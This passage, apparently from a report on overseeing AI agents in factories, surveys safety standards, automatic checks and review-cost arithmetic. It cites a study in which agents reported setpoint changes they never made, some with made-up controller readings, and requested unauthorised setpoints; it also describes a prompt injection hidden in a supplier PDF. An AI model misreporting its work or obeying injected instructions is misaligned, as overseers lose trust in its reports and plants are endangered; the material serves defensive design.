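Standards bodies have only begun to deal with AI that performs a safety function itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more detailed. It sorts AI components by their use and by how well engineers can assess them. Existing safety standards are enough for some components, others need additional methods, and for the rest nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. The report also discusses using a conventional function to supervise the AI and keep the equipment within safe bounds.

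The agent in the invented cell fits the report's separate category for AI that is outside a safety function but can affect it indirectly. Because the document is a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. A follow-on specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. Until a plant has an assessed method for its particular AI component, it is safer to leave safety functions to conventional hardware and software.

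### The 2025 guidance for operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly write in their joint guidance, which NSA (2025) announced on 3 December 2025, that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reason is that a model can produce a plausible but false reading or recommendation, and an operator may act on it. They add that people remain responsible for functional safety whatever tools they use.

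Where AI changes control logic, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to set the points where a person steps in. In the invented cell, any heater adjustment could wait for the supervisor if a second thermometer on the washer differed from the main sensor by more than five degrees. This has an advantage over waiting for the agent to ask for help, because an agent with one faulty sensor has no evidence that anything is wrong.

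Under the guidance, operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. It includes no figures, so each plant has to choose its own. The invented cell might switch back to offsets entered by operators whenever more than three in a batch of 100 prove wrong. If the true error rate were still 1%, chance alone would trigger this in about 2% of batches. At 200 offsets a day, that means an unnecessary switch about every five weeks. A higher threshold would cause fewer unnecessary switches but would leave a failing agent in control for longer.

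Falling back also requires staff who can still do the work without the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills and recommend training people to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. They also want plants' existing safety and incident procedures to cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it.

The guidance is voluntary. It is written for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, which may not include a supplier of pump housings. Its advice on fallback and intervention points would still suit that supplier's plant, because none of it depends on the plant being critical infrastructure.

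### Europe's draft rules for medicines

The strictest proposal comes from medicines manufacturing, where companies must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP). European inspectors drafted *Annex 22* with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. The draft covers models that no longer learn once in use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models fall outside it and "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In non-critical work, qualified staff must take responsibility for whether the output suits its purpose.

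For the models it does cover, the draft lets a company do less testing if a person makes the final decision. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility in the model's intended use, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. For critical processes and lightly tested models, this may mean checking every output.

Checking every output can still miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated how serious manufacturing deviations were. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable on its own. Only a periodic review of several months of results showed that one site, which only did packaging, never received a high rating. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products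 and relied on words such as "sterile", which rarely came up at the packaging site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

Industry objected to several parts of the draft. ISPE (2025), the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, argues that the split between critical and non-critical uses is too crude because risk comes in degrees, and that the draft never explains what counts as a direct impact. It wants companies to be allowed to use generative models in critical work if they can justify the risk. It also fears that requiring companies to review every output would discourage them from using machine learning, and prefers automatic monitoring that sends only anomalies to experts.

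Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that the word "agent" never appears in the draft, but its exclusion of generative AI would still cover an agent built on a language model. Drapeau also shows why deleting the exclusion wouldn't be enough. The draft requires test data that the model has never seen, but a company that rents a language model can't inspect its training data. It also requires control over changes, but a supplier can change a rented model on its own schedule. Drapeau instead proposes qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for one defined task. The company would test whether that person catches specific faults, such as an invented reference, which is more demanding than a general course on AI.

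The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been reconsidering the exclusion. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The agency asked experts how reliably guardrails (technical controls on a model's behaviour) can stop fabricated data and wrong recommendations, how much human oversight would still be necessary, and whether any critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards. The drafting group reviewed the experts' evidence in private on the second day.

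In notes from a February meeting, EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 public comments and expected to publish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of the year. Publication has since moved to early 2027, according to its June minutes (EMA, 2026). The annex was still a draft in early November, so the exclusion is not yet binding and may change. A medicines manufacturer planning an agent now would be wise to keep it out of critical uses and design its other uses so that a qualified person can check its work.

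### EU law on AI and machinery

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, the supplier must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a stop button or a veto window may be enough if people can use it effectively.

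As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

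Many factory agents will fall outside the high-risk class, since changing a tool offset or ordering a bearing doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. AI that acts as a safety component can be high-risk, and so can some software for managing workers. In the invented cell, the agent assigns a technician to each repair. Choosing whoever is qualified and on shift probably raises no legal problem. If the agent began assigning jobs by how quickly each technician had worked in the past, then even with no change to how the machines run, it could fall under the Annex III category for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour.

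Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which covers the equipment itself, is due to apply from 20 January 2027, and until then the older Machinery Directive remains in force. Both require interlocked guards to prevent dangerous movements from starting while the guard is open. The regulation adds requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and that change their own behaviour.

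The regulation is more specific about people who supervise autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless trucks. A remote supervisor may start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position, only while they can see its working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working. The milling machines in the invented cell don't move around, but the same condition would be sensible for any remote start.

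Because the AI Act and machinery law overlap, a machine builder should check the amended annexes to find out which law sets the detailed duties for an AI safety component. If a factory adds an agent to an existing machine, the change may count as a substantial modification under the machinery regulation when it affects safety in a way the original manufacturer did not plan for and the machine then needs new guards that alter its safety controls. The factory would then take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modified machine.

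## Automatic checks to apply before asking a person

The agent in the hypothetical cell can't perform restarts or safety tests, but it still takes 235 actions a day. Software can refuse many of the wrong ones in a fraction of a second, before a supervisor has to review them. It works best when the error shows up in a number or a record, such as an offset that is too large or a job sent to a machine that is down for repair.

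### Permissions and limits

The simplest check is a list of what the agent's account may change. The next is a set of fixed limits, held outside the agent, on what it may change and by how much. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested both on a South Korean test plant that dries air for industrial dry rooms. Agents could change the plant's setpoints, the target values for its controllers, only through one separate program. For each command, the program checked whether the agent had permission to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently made a change. It also limited the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and enforced a wait between changes. It then wrote the value, read it back from the controller and logged the command.

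Over 14 runs, the program received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a setpoint that was off limits in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a change in a single step. A plant should expect fewer refusals, because Joo and Kim deliberately didn't tell the agents which setpoint they could use. But 11 of the 15 forbidden requests were for the chilled water, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air, so they made engineering sense even though they were unauthorised. Despite the refusals, the agents reached the target temperature or humidity in 12 of the 14 runs.

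The checking program's log was as useful as the limits. In at least four runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes in that time, four of them with made-up controller readings. Supervisors should rely on the log rather than the agent's account of its work.

Permissions and limits stop changes to the wrong thing or of the wrong size, but they don't stop a small, permitted change that is wrong. If a tool in the invented cell needs an offset of −0.01 mm and the agent requests +0.01 mm, the request passes every limit. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes the same gap in a coating machine. The machine's control software restricts what the agent can do to it but has no model of the coating process, so a recipe can respect every limit and still produce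 a bad mirror.

### Limits that are too wide or too tight

Owners can set the limits on many machines so loosely that they hardly matter. Haas' *Avoiding That Crash* describes a setting on the company's machine tools that prompts for confirmation when someone changes an offset by more than a chosen amount. The owner can set that amount as high as 99.9999, or to zero to turn the feature off. A setting of 0.5 mm, like the wide Fanuc limits, would prevent a crash in the invented cell but not scrap.

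The Haas setting also depends on a person standing at the machine to answer yes or no. If an agent can answer the question, it can confirm its own mistake. Beckhoff's *Maximum position change of the compensation* describes a weaker control, which only issues a warning when an external correction moves an axis too far and doesn't repeat the warning while the correction stays above the limit. For an agent, the check has to refuse the request or hold it for a person.

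Tight limits can also prevent an agent from completing its task. In Joo and Kim's temperature runs, the limit on total change allowed the room to warm by only about 0.5 °C, although the task required 0.6 °C. One run ended after five refusals in a row because the agent kept requesting more warming.

A plant can test a proposed limit on several months of past changes that turned out well. If the limit would have refused 2% of them, the hypothetical cell, with 200 offsets a day, would see about four needless refusals daily, and a supervisor may have to review each one. Engineers should then send deliberately wrong values, with no part in the machine, to confirm that the limit refuses them.

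### When someone manipulates the agent's inputs

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an instruction in a supplier's PDF to change an offset by 1 mm. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. If the plant's only protection is a sentence in the agent's instructions that limits offset changes to 0.01 mm, the attacker's instruction may override it.

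A limit outside the agent still holds because the program that enforces it never reads the PDF. It compares the requested 1 mm with the 0.01 mm limit and rejects the request, whatever led the agent to make it. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the model being correct. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) makes this argument for checking every action against the real state of the system before carrying it out.

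This is only true if the agent has no way around the limit. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends enforcing limits on travel and speed in the equipment's firmware or control layer where possible. It also suggests placing a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system, which keeps working even if someone changes the agent's code. A lock that exists only in the agent's tools does not stop programs that connect to the equipment directly. The agent's account must also be unable to edit the limits.

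An attacker can still misuse whatever the limits allow. In the invented cell, a manipulated agent could spend the whole weekly parts budget on things nobody needs and shift every tool by the full 0.04 mm allowed. The plant can estimate this worst case in advance by assuming that the agent uses every permission to the maximum. The plant should also try to defeat its own limits, which the developers of the mirror-coating system had not yet done.

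### Checking a request against the state of the plant

Consistency rules compare a request with other information about the plant. In the invented cell, they could block an order for a part that is already in stock, or an offset that would increase the measured error.

In March 2025, NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, published a procedure for automatic checks as recommendation NE 178. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the procedure covers requests that outside software sends to a plant's control system. In *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, Pakala and Diedrich (2024) used an earlier draft of the procedure to build a version for a single water tank.

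In their example, outside software asks the plant to close the valve that fills the tank. One server confirms that the sender may make this request and applies rules written by the plant's owner. A second server finds the right valve and reads the water level from the tank's own sensor. If the level is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum, the server refuses the request. Because the server doesn't rely on the sender for the water level, a mistaken or manipulated sender can't get past this check by giving a false level.

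Under NE 178, the plant also carries out either all the changes in a request or none of them. In the bearing case, this would prevent the system from taking machine 3 out of service if machine 2 lacked the fixture for the 90 housings it was about to receive.

These rules catch contradictions, so they miss errors when the records all agree. The mistaken bearing diagnosis would pass, because the actions the agent bases on it are consistent with each other.

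### Trying the action in a digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model of a machine or process, kept up to date with data from the real one. It can predict the effect of an action that looks harmless. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) designed a loop in which an agent proposes an action, the twin simulates it and a validator checks the result. If the action fails the check, the agent receives the reason and tries again. After a set number of failures, a conservative fallback program or a person takes over. In 180 randomly generated fault-recovery problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a permitted sequence of steps within five retries. In a factory, each successful retry could spare a supervisor from handling a refused action, although a permitted sequence isn't always a good one.

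*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested an automatic check on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products. An agent set new purity targets every five minutes. Before each change, the software copied the state of the column, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the result against nine limits. If the result broke any limit, the column kept the last targets that had passed.

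At one operating point, the feed to the column rose by 20%. In six of ten runs without the check, the purity drifted and the agent kept adopting the drifted value as its new target. The check reduced the accumulated error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.8, but it allowed the first steps of the drift because each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time it began blocking, the last accepted target had also drifted, so the column fell back to a bad value. The check also blocked the agent's attempt to return to the correct target. A one-line change to the agent's instructions stopped the drift in all ten runs.

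In a larger test, the check blocked 590 proposals. It blocked 534 of them because the required purity of 99% was also the safety limit, so the smallest overshoot counted as a violation. In 221 cases, the software rejected the correct target and replaced it with the same target. At one operating point, all 50 runs stopped at the first step. A plant therefore needs some room between its normal target and the safety limit, or its checks will keep interrupting good work.

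Rosenthal's twin was also an exact copy of the simulated column, except that it assumed a constant feed. A real twin has errors, and the worst are those it shares with the agent. In the earlier example of the dirty measuring probe, a twin that used the same readings would predict that enlarging the bore improves the part, so the wrong offset would pass the check. A hand-held bore gauge would reveal the error because it doesn't depend on the probe.

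### Trying one part and undoing the change

Staged execution applies a change to one part, measures that part and continues only if it is good. Machine tools can already do this. SolidWorks' *Stop If Tolerance Exceeded* documents a setting that stops the machining program when a probe finds a measurement out of tolerance. In the invented cell, a wrong offset would spoil one housing but not the next 90, as long as the probe is clean.

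One good part is weak evidence that a change won't cause occasional faults. If a new cutting speed spoils 10% of parts, the first part will still pass nine times out of ten, and the cell would need to check 22 parts for a 90% chance of finding a bad one. Checking the first part is also a poor fit for the cell's aerospace parts, because even one may cost EUR 20,000 and a probe can't detect damage below the surface. It would be better to use a test piece of the same metal, which staff can cut open.

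Automatic reversal restores the earlier setting if something goes wrong after a change. NAMUR's NE 194 (2024) describes how a control system can do this when outside software writes its setpoints. The control system checks that values stay within limits, don't change too fast and haven't frozen. A frozen value may mean that a sensor or program has stuck. A watchdog checks whether the outside software is still running, and fallback logic takes over when that software switches off.

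Reversal works only for errors that show up quickly in the measurements and can still be undone. An abrupt reversal may also cause problems. In *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley warn that halting an agent suddenly can leave equipment in an unsafe state. The drift in Rosenthal's fallback suggests that the plant should return to a setting a person has approved, because the most recent accepted setting may already be wrong. The plant should also block the agent from repeating the same change immediately after a reversal.

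### MAKA and the titanium blades

A critic agent is a second AI agent that reviews the first one's work. Unlike most of the checks above, which are fixed rules and simulations, it can consider questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an answer addresses the request. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA (multi-agent knowledge analysis), a system that combines a critic with several of the other checks. MAKA recommends corrections for machining errors, and a person must approve each one before anyone uses it.

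MAKA has four agents. The central agent interprets an engineer's question and sends parts of it to the others. The analysis agent works with the measurements. The knowledge graph agent looks up facts in a database of linked statements extracted from four papers on machining, and it must cite the statements it uses. The critic checks the result.

The analysis agent must get every significant number from a deterministic tool (software that always gives the same output for the same input) instead of doing the arithmetic itself, and it must record which tool produced the number. For example, the cutting tool in the study tilts at 25°, so one software tool splits a correction into a length offset (the correction × cos 25°) and a radius offset (the correction × sin 25°). A correction of 0.1 mm becomes about 0.091 mm in length and 0.042 mm in radius. This rule prevents invented numbers, but the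 agent can still give the right tool the wrong measurements.

The critic checks that the answer fits the question, that every number has a source, that the cited facts support the claims, and that the correction is physically plausible and within limits. A high overall score can't make up for a failed check. The critic then accepts the answer, sends it back for revision or escalates it to a person. If the answer still fails after the maximum number of revisions, the critic must escalate it. The engineer then receives the proposed correction, the failed checks and a list of the missing information.

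Hoang and colleagues machined 16 titanium rotor blades, each about 76 mm long, and scanned them at 30 points arranged in 15 pairs on opposite sides of the blade. For each pair, MAKA subtracts the error that a simulation attributes to the machine's path. It then fits a straight line to the remaining error across the 16 blades in order. The slope shows steady drift, which may come from tool wear. The scatter around the line is the variability:

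variability = √(sum of squared distances from the line ÷ (number of blades − 2))

MAKA divides this variability by the size of the predicted error. Suppose the predicted error is 0.10 mm at two locations, with a variability of 0.01 mm at the first and 0.08 mm at the second. A full correction makes sense at the first. At the second, the next blade might have almost no error or nearly twice the predicted error, so the critic would flag the location for a cautious correction or a person's judgement. The ratio measures how unsteady the machining is, which is separate from any confidence score the model gives its own answer.

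The researchers tested tool use with 75 questions and six openly available models. On questions that needed one tool, a single model often did as well as MAKA. MAKA's advantage grew when one tool's answer had to be fed into another, reaching 87.5 percentage points for one model on two-step questions.

The researchers tested the critic by removing some of the hints about which tools a question required and running each question with and without the critic. They scored the choice of tools from 0 to 1, penalizing both missing and unnecessary tools. The average score rose from 0.29 without the critic to 0.67 with it. In 61% of the trials with missing hints, the run with the critic used every required tool while the run without it left out at least one. This is good evidence that the critic repairs incomplete work. The test did not measure how often the critic stops a wrong offset, which would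 matter most to a plant.

Finally, MAKA proposed corrections in three stages, for the tool's path, the cutting parameters and tool wear. In simulation, the predicted errors fell from around 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) to within about 0.001 inch (0.025 mm) over most of the blade. The researchers did not machine blades to confirm this. Their simulation of how the blade bends also matched the scans better on the location of the errors than on their size, so the size of the predicted improvement should be treated with caution.

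### Critics that share the agent's mistakes

A critic built on the same model as the agent may misread a drawing in the same way. Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time. If its critic misses one error in five, 1% of actions are wrong but accepted. If the critic tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and misses four errors in five, the figure is 4%, and the critic adds little protection. MAKA's tests varied the model but did not compare a critic on the agent's model with one on a different model, so they don't show how large this problem is.

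Rosenthal's critic uses written rules, which can't repeat a model's misreading but cover only what someone thought to include. Several of MAKA's checks, such as tracing a number to the tool that produced it or comparing an offset with a limit, could also run as ordinary code. A plant could run those first and use a model-based critic for the rest, preferably with a different model and an independent source of measurements.

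### How many actions still need a person

Each check should be able to stop an action by itself. In a plant, for example, a missing permission should block an action even if the simulation result is good. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial AI advice, applies this principle by giving no overall ranking to advice that fails any essential test.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four groups: allow, simulate first, ask a person and block. On 96 test cases from outside manufacturing, the software sent 29% to a person. That figure doesn't predict the share in a factory, because Wang built the test set so that 29% of the cases should go to a person. Wang also distinguishes systems that can pause an action from those that only receive a record of it afterwards. A plant should find out which kind it has before relying on a check for protection.

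In the invented cell, one of the 20 daily job re-sequencings is wrong on average. If automatic checks stopped half of the wrong ones and no correct ones, the error rate among the rest would fall from 5% to about 2.6%, and the expected loss per re-sequencing would fall from EUR 75 to about EUR 38. With equally effective checks, feed and speed changes on aerospace parts would still have an expected loss of about EUR 305 per change. The plant should measure expected losses after the checks are in place and use those lower figures to decide which actions are worth a supervisor's time.

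## Setting the threshold at which review pays

In the invented cell, automatic checks permit many actions, a few of which are still wrong. A supervisor could catch some of these, but every review takes time. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much would be lost if it were, and how much the review costs.

### The break-even formula

Call the probability of error p, the loss L and the review cost r, which includes the reviewer's time and any delay. Without a review, the expected cost of an action is p × L. With a perfect reviewer, no wrong action goes through, so the cost is always r. Review is cheaper when r is less than p × L, which means when

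p > r ÷ L

Suppose a supervisor's time costs EUR 1 a minute, checking a job re-sequencing takes six minutes, and a wrong re-sequencing loses EUR 1,500. Review then pays when the probability of error exceeds 6 ÷ 1,500, or 0.4%. The supervisor should therefore review even a schedule that is 99.5% likely to be right, because 200 such reviews would cost EUR 1,200 and prevent one loss of EUR 1,500 on average.

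*Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) expresses the rule in terms of confidence, with the agent escalating when its probability of being right is below 1 − r ÷ L. The paper proves that this threshold minimizes expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate and both costs are known and fixed. Neither condition is safe to assume. The eight language models tested in the paper also differed widely in how readily they escalated.

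Long before AI agents, Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* reports that, under Chow's cost model, the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers decisions where one kind of mistake costs more than another. A bank, for example, may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. With Elkan's illustrative figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $100 payment only above about 15%. Losses also vary within a class of factory actions. In the invented cell, a 15-minute review of a speed change would break even at a 0.75% chance of loss for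 a EUR 2,000 bracket and at less than 0.04% for a EUR 40,000 casing.

### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

Real reviewers miss some errors. If the catch rate is c, a review costs r and still lets through an expected loss of p × (1 − c) × L. The review therefore prevents p × c × L and pays when

p > r ÷ (c × L)

If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the threshold error rate for re-sequencing rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. No error rate would justify the cost of a reviewer who catches nothing.

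Reviewers also reject some good actions. If they reject a share f of the correct ones and each rejection wastes G, the threshold becomes

p > (r + f × G) ÷ (c × L + f × G)

If the supervisor rejects 5% of good re-sequencings, each of which would have saved EUR 40, the threshold rises to about 0.67%. If waiting for the supervisor also costs EUR 10 each time, r rises from EUR 6 to EUR 16 and the threshold to 1.5%. In this example, the delay raises the threshold far more than the wrong rejections do.

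The cost of a rejection is easy to miscount. Elkan criticises a public dataset on bank loans that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. Elkan recommends measuring every gain and loss from the position just before the decision. If letting a good schedule through already counts as a EUR 40 gain in the invented cell, the supervisor's rejection of it shouldn't also count as a EUR 40 loss.

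### When someone else decides afresh

The formulas so far describe a reviewer who checks the agent's proposal. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a different arrangement, in which a small language model hands its task to a stronger one that produces its own answer. If the stronger model is right with probability q, handing over costs r plus an expected loss of (1 − q) × L. Once the smaller model has finished its own attempt, handing over pays when

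p > (1 − q) + r ÷ L

The same formula works if the stronger party is a person. Suppose a planner in the invented cell ignores the agent's schedule, writes a new one in six minutes and is right 98% of the time. The threshold is 2% + 0.4% = 2.4%, nearly five times the threshold for a supervisor who checks the agent's schedule with an 80% catch rate. If the planner were right only 94% of the time, the threshold would be 6.4%, and handing over a typical schedule would make matters worse because the agent's average error rate is 5%.

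The thresholds differ because a new decision can replace a good schedule with a bad one, while a missed error leaves the agent's schedule unchanged. Shaikh's formula also uses the same q for every task, but a schedule that confuses the agent may confuse the planner too. In Shaikh's simulation, handing over only the doubtful tasks gave 96% accuracy, compared with 90% when every task went to the stronger model. Shaikh attributes this advantage to the fixed q and expects it to shrink or disappear if the stronger model does worse on hard tasks.

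### The thresholds in the invented cell

The following table uses the error rates and losses from the cell's inventory. It assumes labour at EUR 1 a minute, a catch rate of 80%, no wrong rejections and no cost of delay.

| Action (all figures invented) | Review time | Break-even error rate | Estimated error rate | Net saving per day if staff review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tool offset | 2 minutes | 0.625% | 1% | EUR 240 |
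| Job re-sequencing | 6 minutes | 0.5% | 5% | EUR 1,080 |
| Spare-part order | 3 minutes | 1.25% | 2% | EUR 18 |
| Feed or speed change on an aerospace part | 15 minutes | 0.094% | 3% | EUR 2,325 |

On these averages, every class merits review. Reviewing everything takes 625 minutes a day and saves EUR 3,663 after paying for the supervisors' time. But 625 minutes is about two-thirds of the two supervisors' working day, and if reviewing displaces more valuable work, EUR 1 a minute undervalues their time.

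The case for reviewing offsets is weak. These reviews take 400 of the 625 minutes, and each saves only EUR 1.20 after labour, so a delay costing more than that would make the review lose money.

The result also changes if the automatic checks stop half the wrong actions in each class and no correct ones. The error rate then falls to about 0.5% for offsets and 1% for parts orders, both below break-even. The supervisors would review only re-sequencings and feed changes, which would take about 195 minutes a day.

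The plant can save even more if it can tell risky actions from safe ones within a class. Suppose 180 of the daily offsets have a 0.3% chance of being wrong and the other 20 have a 7.3% chance, so the average is still 1%. Reviewing only those 20 takes 40 minutes and saves EUR 427 net, compared with EUR 240 for reviewing all 200.

Setting this threshold depends on good estimates for individual actions. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which of a language model's content-moderation decisions to send to a person. With OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini on one set of texts, trusting every decision cost an estimated $127. The best of three standard uncertainty measures raised the cost to $132 because it sent people too many correct decisions. A separate model trained to predict errors reduced the cost to $38.

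*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Likewise, a plant could test several thresholds for each class of action on past cases and keep the one that would have cost the least.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories have used the same arithmetic to decide whether to inspect parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. The plant divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective one. Inspecting no parts is cheapest if the share of defective parts is below that ratio, and inspecting all of them is cheapest if it is above.

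In one of Deming's examples, testing a circuit for a television costs $0.30 and repairing a set with a bad circuit costs $30, so the break-even defect rate is 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits are defective, but the company tests them all. This wastes almost $0.30 on each circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them.

Each inspection has the same expected saving or loss, so the cheapest plan is to inspect every part or none. At the break-even point, inspecting any share of the parts costs the same. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* reaches a similar result for production with several stages. Under certain conditions, the best plan is to inspect either the whole batch or nothing at each stage. The rule also applies to an agent's actions if the plant knows only the average error rate for the class, but not once the plant can estimate the risk of each action,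 as it can for the 20 risky offsets.

A random sample also gives little direct protection. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) gives the example of a supplier with three defective parts in its last million. A delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects, and inspecting 260 of them raises this only to 99.7%.

Deming's rule assumes the process is in statistical control, meaning defects vary only at random around a stable level. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, argues that a manufacturer cannot rationally predict its product or costs without such control, and that factories have to work to achieve it. An agent's error rate can change whenever the model, materials or machines change.

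Suppose the invented cell has reduced its offset error rate to 0.4% and stopped reviewing offsets. After 60 working days, a new batch of cutting inserts wears differently, and the error rate jumps to 5% for three days. The average over the 63 days is 0.62%, just below the 0.625% threshold. But on each of the three bad days, reviewing every offset would have saved EUR 2,800 after labour costs.

Baudin suggests treating even one defect from a very reliable supplier as evidence that something has changed, and inspecting every part until performance recovers. That rule would be too sensitive for an agent that is wrong 0.4% of the time, because at 200 offsets a day the agent would make an error on most days even if nothing had changed. The cell would need to start full review only after an unusual number of errors.

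Some processes never become stable enough to stop inspecting. Papadakis analysed several manufacturing cases in which full inspection had saved money. Deming aimed to improve processes until full inspection was unnecessary, but several of these factories hadn't achieved that after a long period.

### Acting, asking briefly or reviewing fully

An agent can also ask a person a short question. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high.

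Horvitz plots the expected value of each option as a straight line against the probability. The best option at any point is the one with the highest line. The program switches options where the highest lines cross, so three options can give two thresholds.

For a factory agent, the options are to act, ask a brief question or request a full review. In the invented cell, a supervisor might spend one minute answering "Is the order for customer A still urgent?" and catch 40% of wrong re-sequencings. The full six-minute review catches 80%. The question breaks even at 1 ÷ (0.4 × 1,500), or 0.17%. To justify the full review, the five extra minutes must pay for themselves through the extra 40 percentage points of errors caught:

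p > (6 − 1) ÷ ((0.8 − 0.4) × 1,500) = 0.83%

The agent should therefore act alone below 0.17%, ask between 0.17% and 0.83%, and escalate for a full review above that.

If the interruption from each request loses the supervisor an extra five minutes of concentration, the brief question costs EUR 6 and the full review EUR 11. The brief question is then never the cheapest option, so the agent should switch directly from acting to full review at about 0.92%.

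How disruptive an interruption is also depends on when it comes. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes a statistical model that infers what a user is paying attention to and uses this to estimate how disruptive an alert would be. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani found that a short wait often helps. When an alert arrived at a disruptive moment, one person reached a less disruptive one after an average of 11 seconds and another, a software developer, after 101 seconds. A question about a schedule could wait two minutes while a supervisor finishes setting up a machine, but a feed change on a part already being cut would need review sooner.

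### Losses that are hard to estimate

The loss is usually the least certain figure in the formula. Baudin calls Deming's inspection rule "logically unimpeachable" but points out that damage to a company's reputation dominates the cost of accepting a defect and is hard to quantify. Deming says nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the business lost as a result.

Companies estimate the costs of review and error anyway. Bachar and colleagues multiplied review time by the reviewers' hourly rate and estimated the loss from an error as the future business lost when customers leave. By their estimate, a review cost about 64% as much as an error, compared with 1% or less in the invented cell. They treated both costs as fixed but acknowledge that in practice costs vary with the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise.

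A plant can test whether its decision survives a bad estimate. This table shows the break-even error rates for the invented cell under different assumptions:

| Action | Estimated error rate | Loss doubled | Original figures | Loss halved | Loss halved and catch rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tool offset | 1% | 0.31% | 0.625% | 1.25% | 2% |
| Job re-sequencing | 5% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.6% |
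| Spare-part order | 2% | 0.625% | 1.25% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Feed or speed change | 3% | 0.047% | 0.094% | 0.19% | 0.3% |

Reviewing re-sequencings and feed changes pays in every column. For offsets and parts orders, review no longer pays if the loss is halved. With the original losses and a catch rate of 50%, reviewing either would exactly break even.

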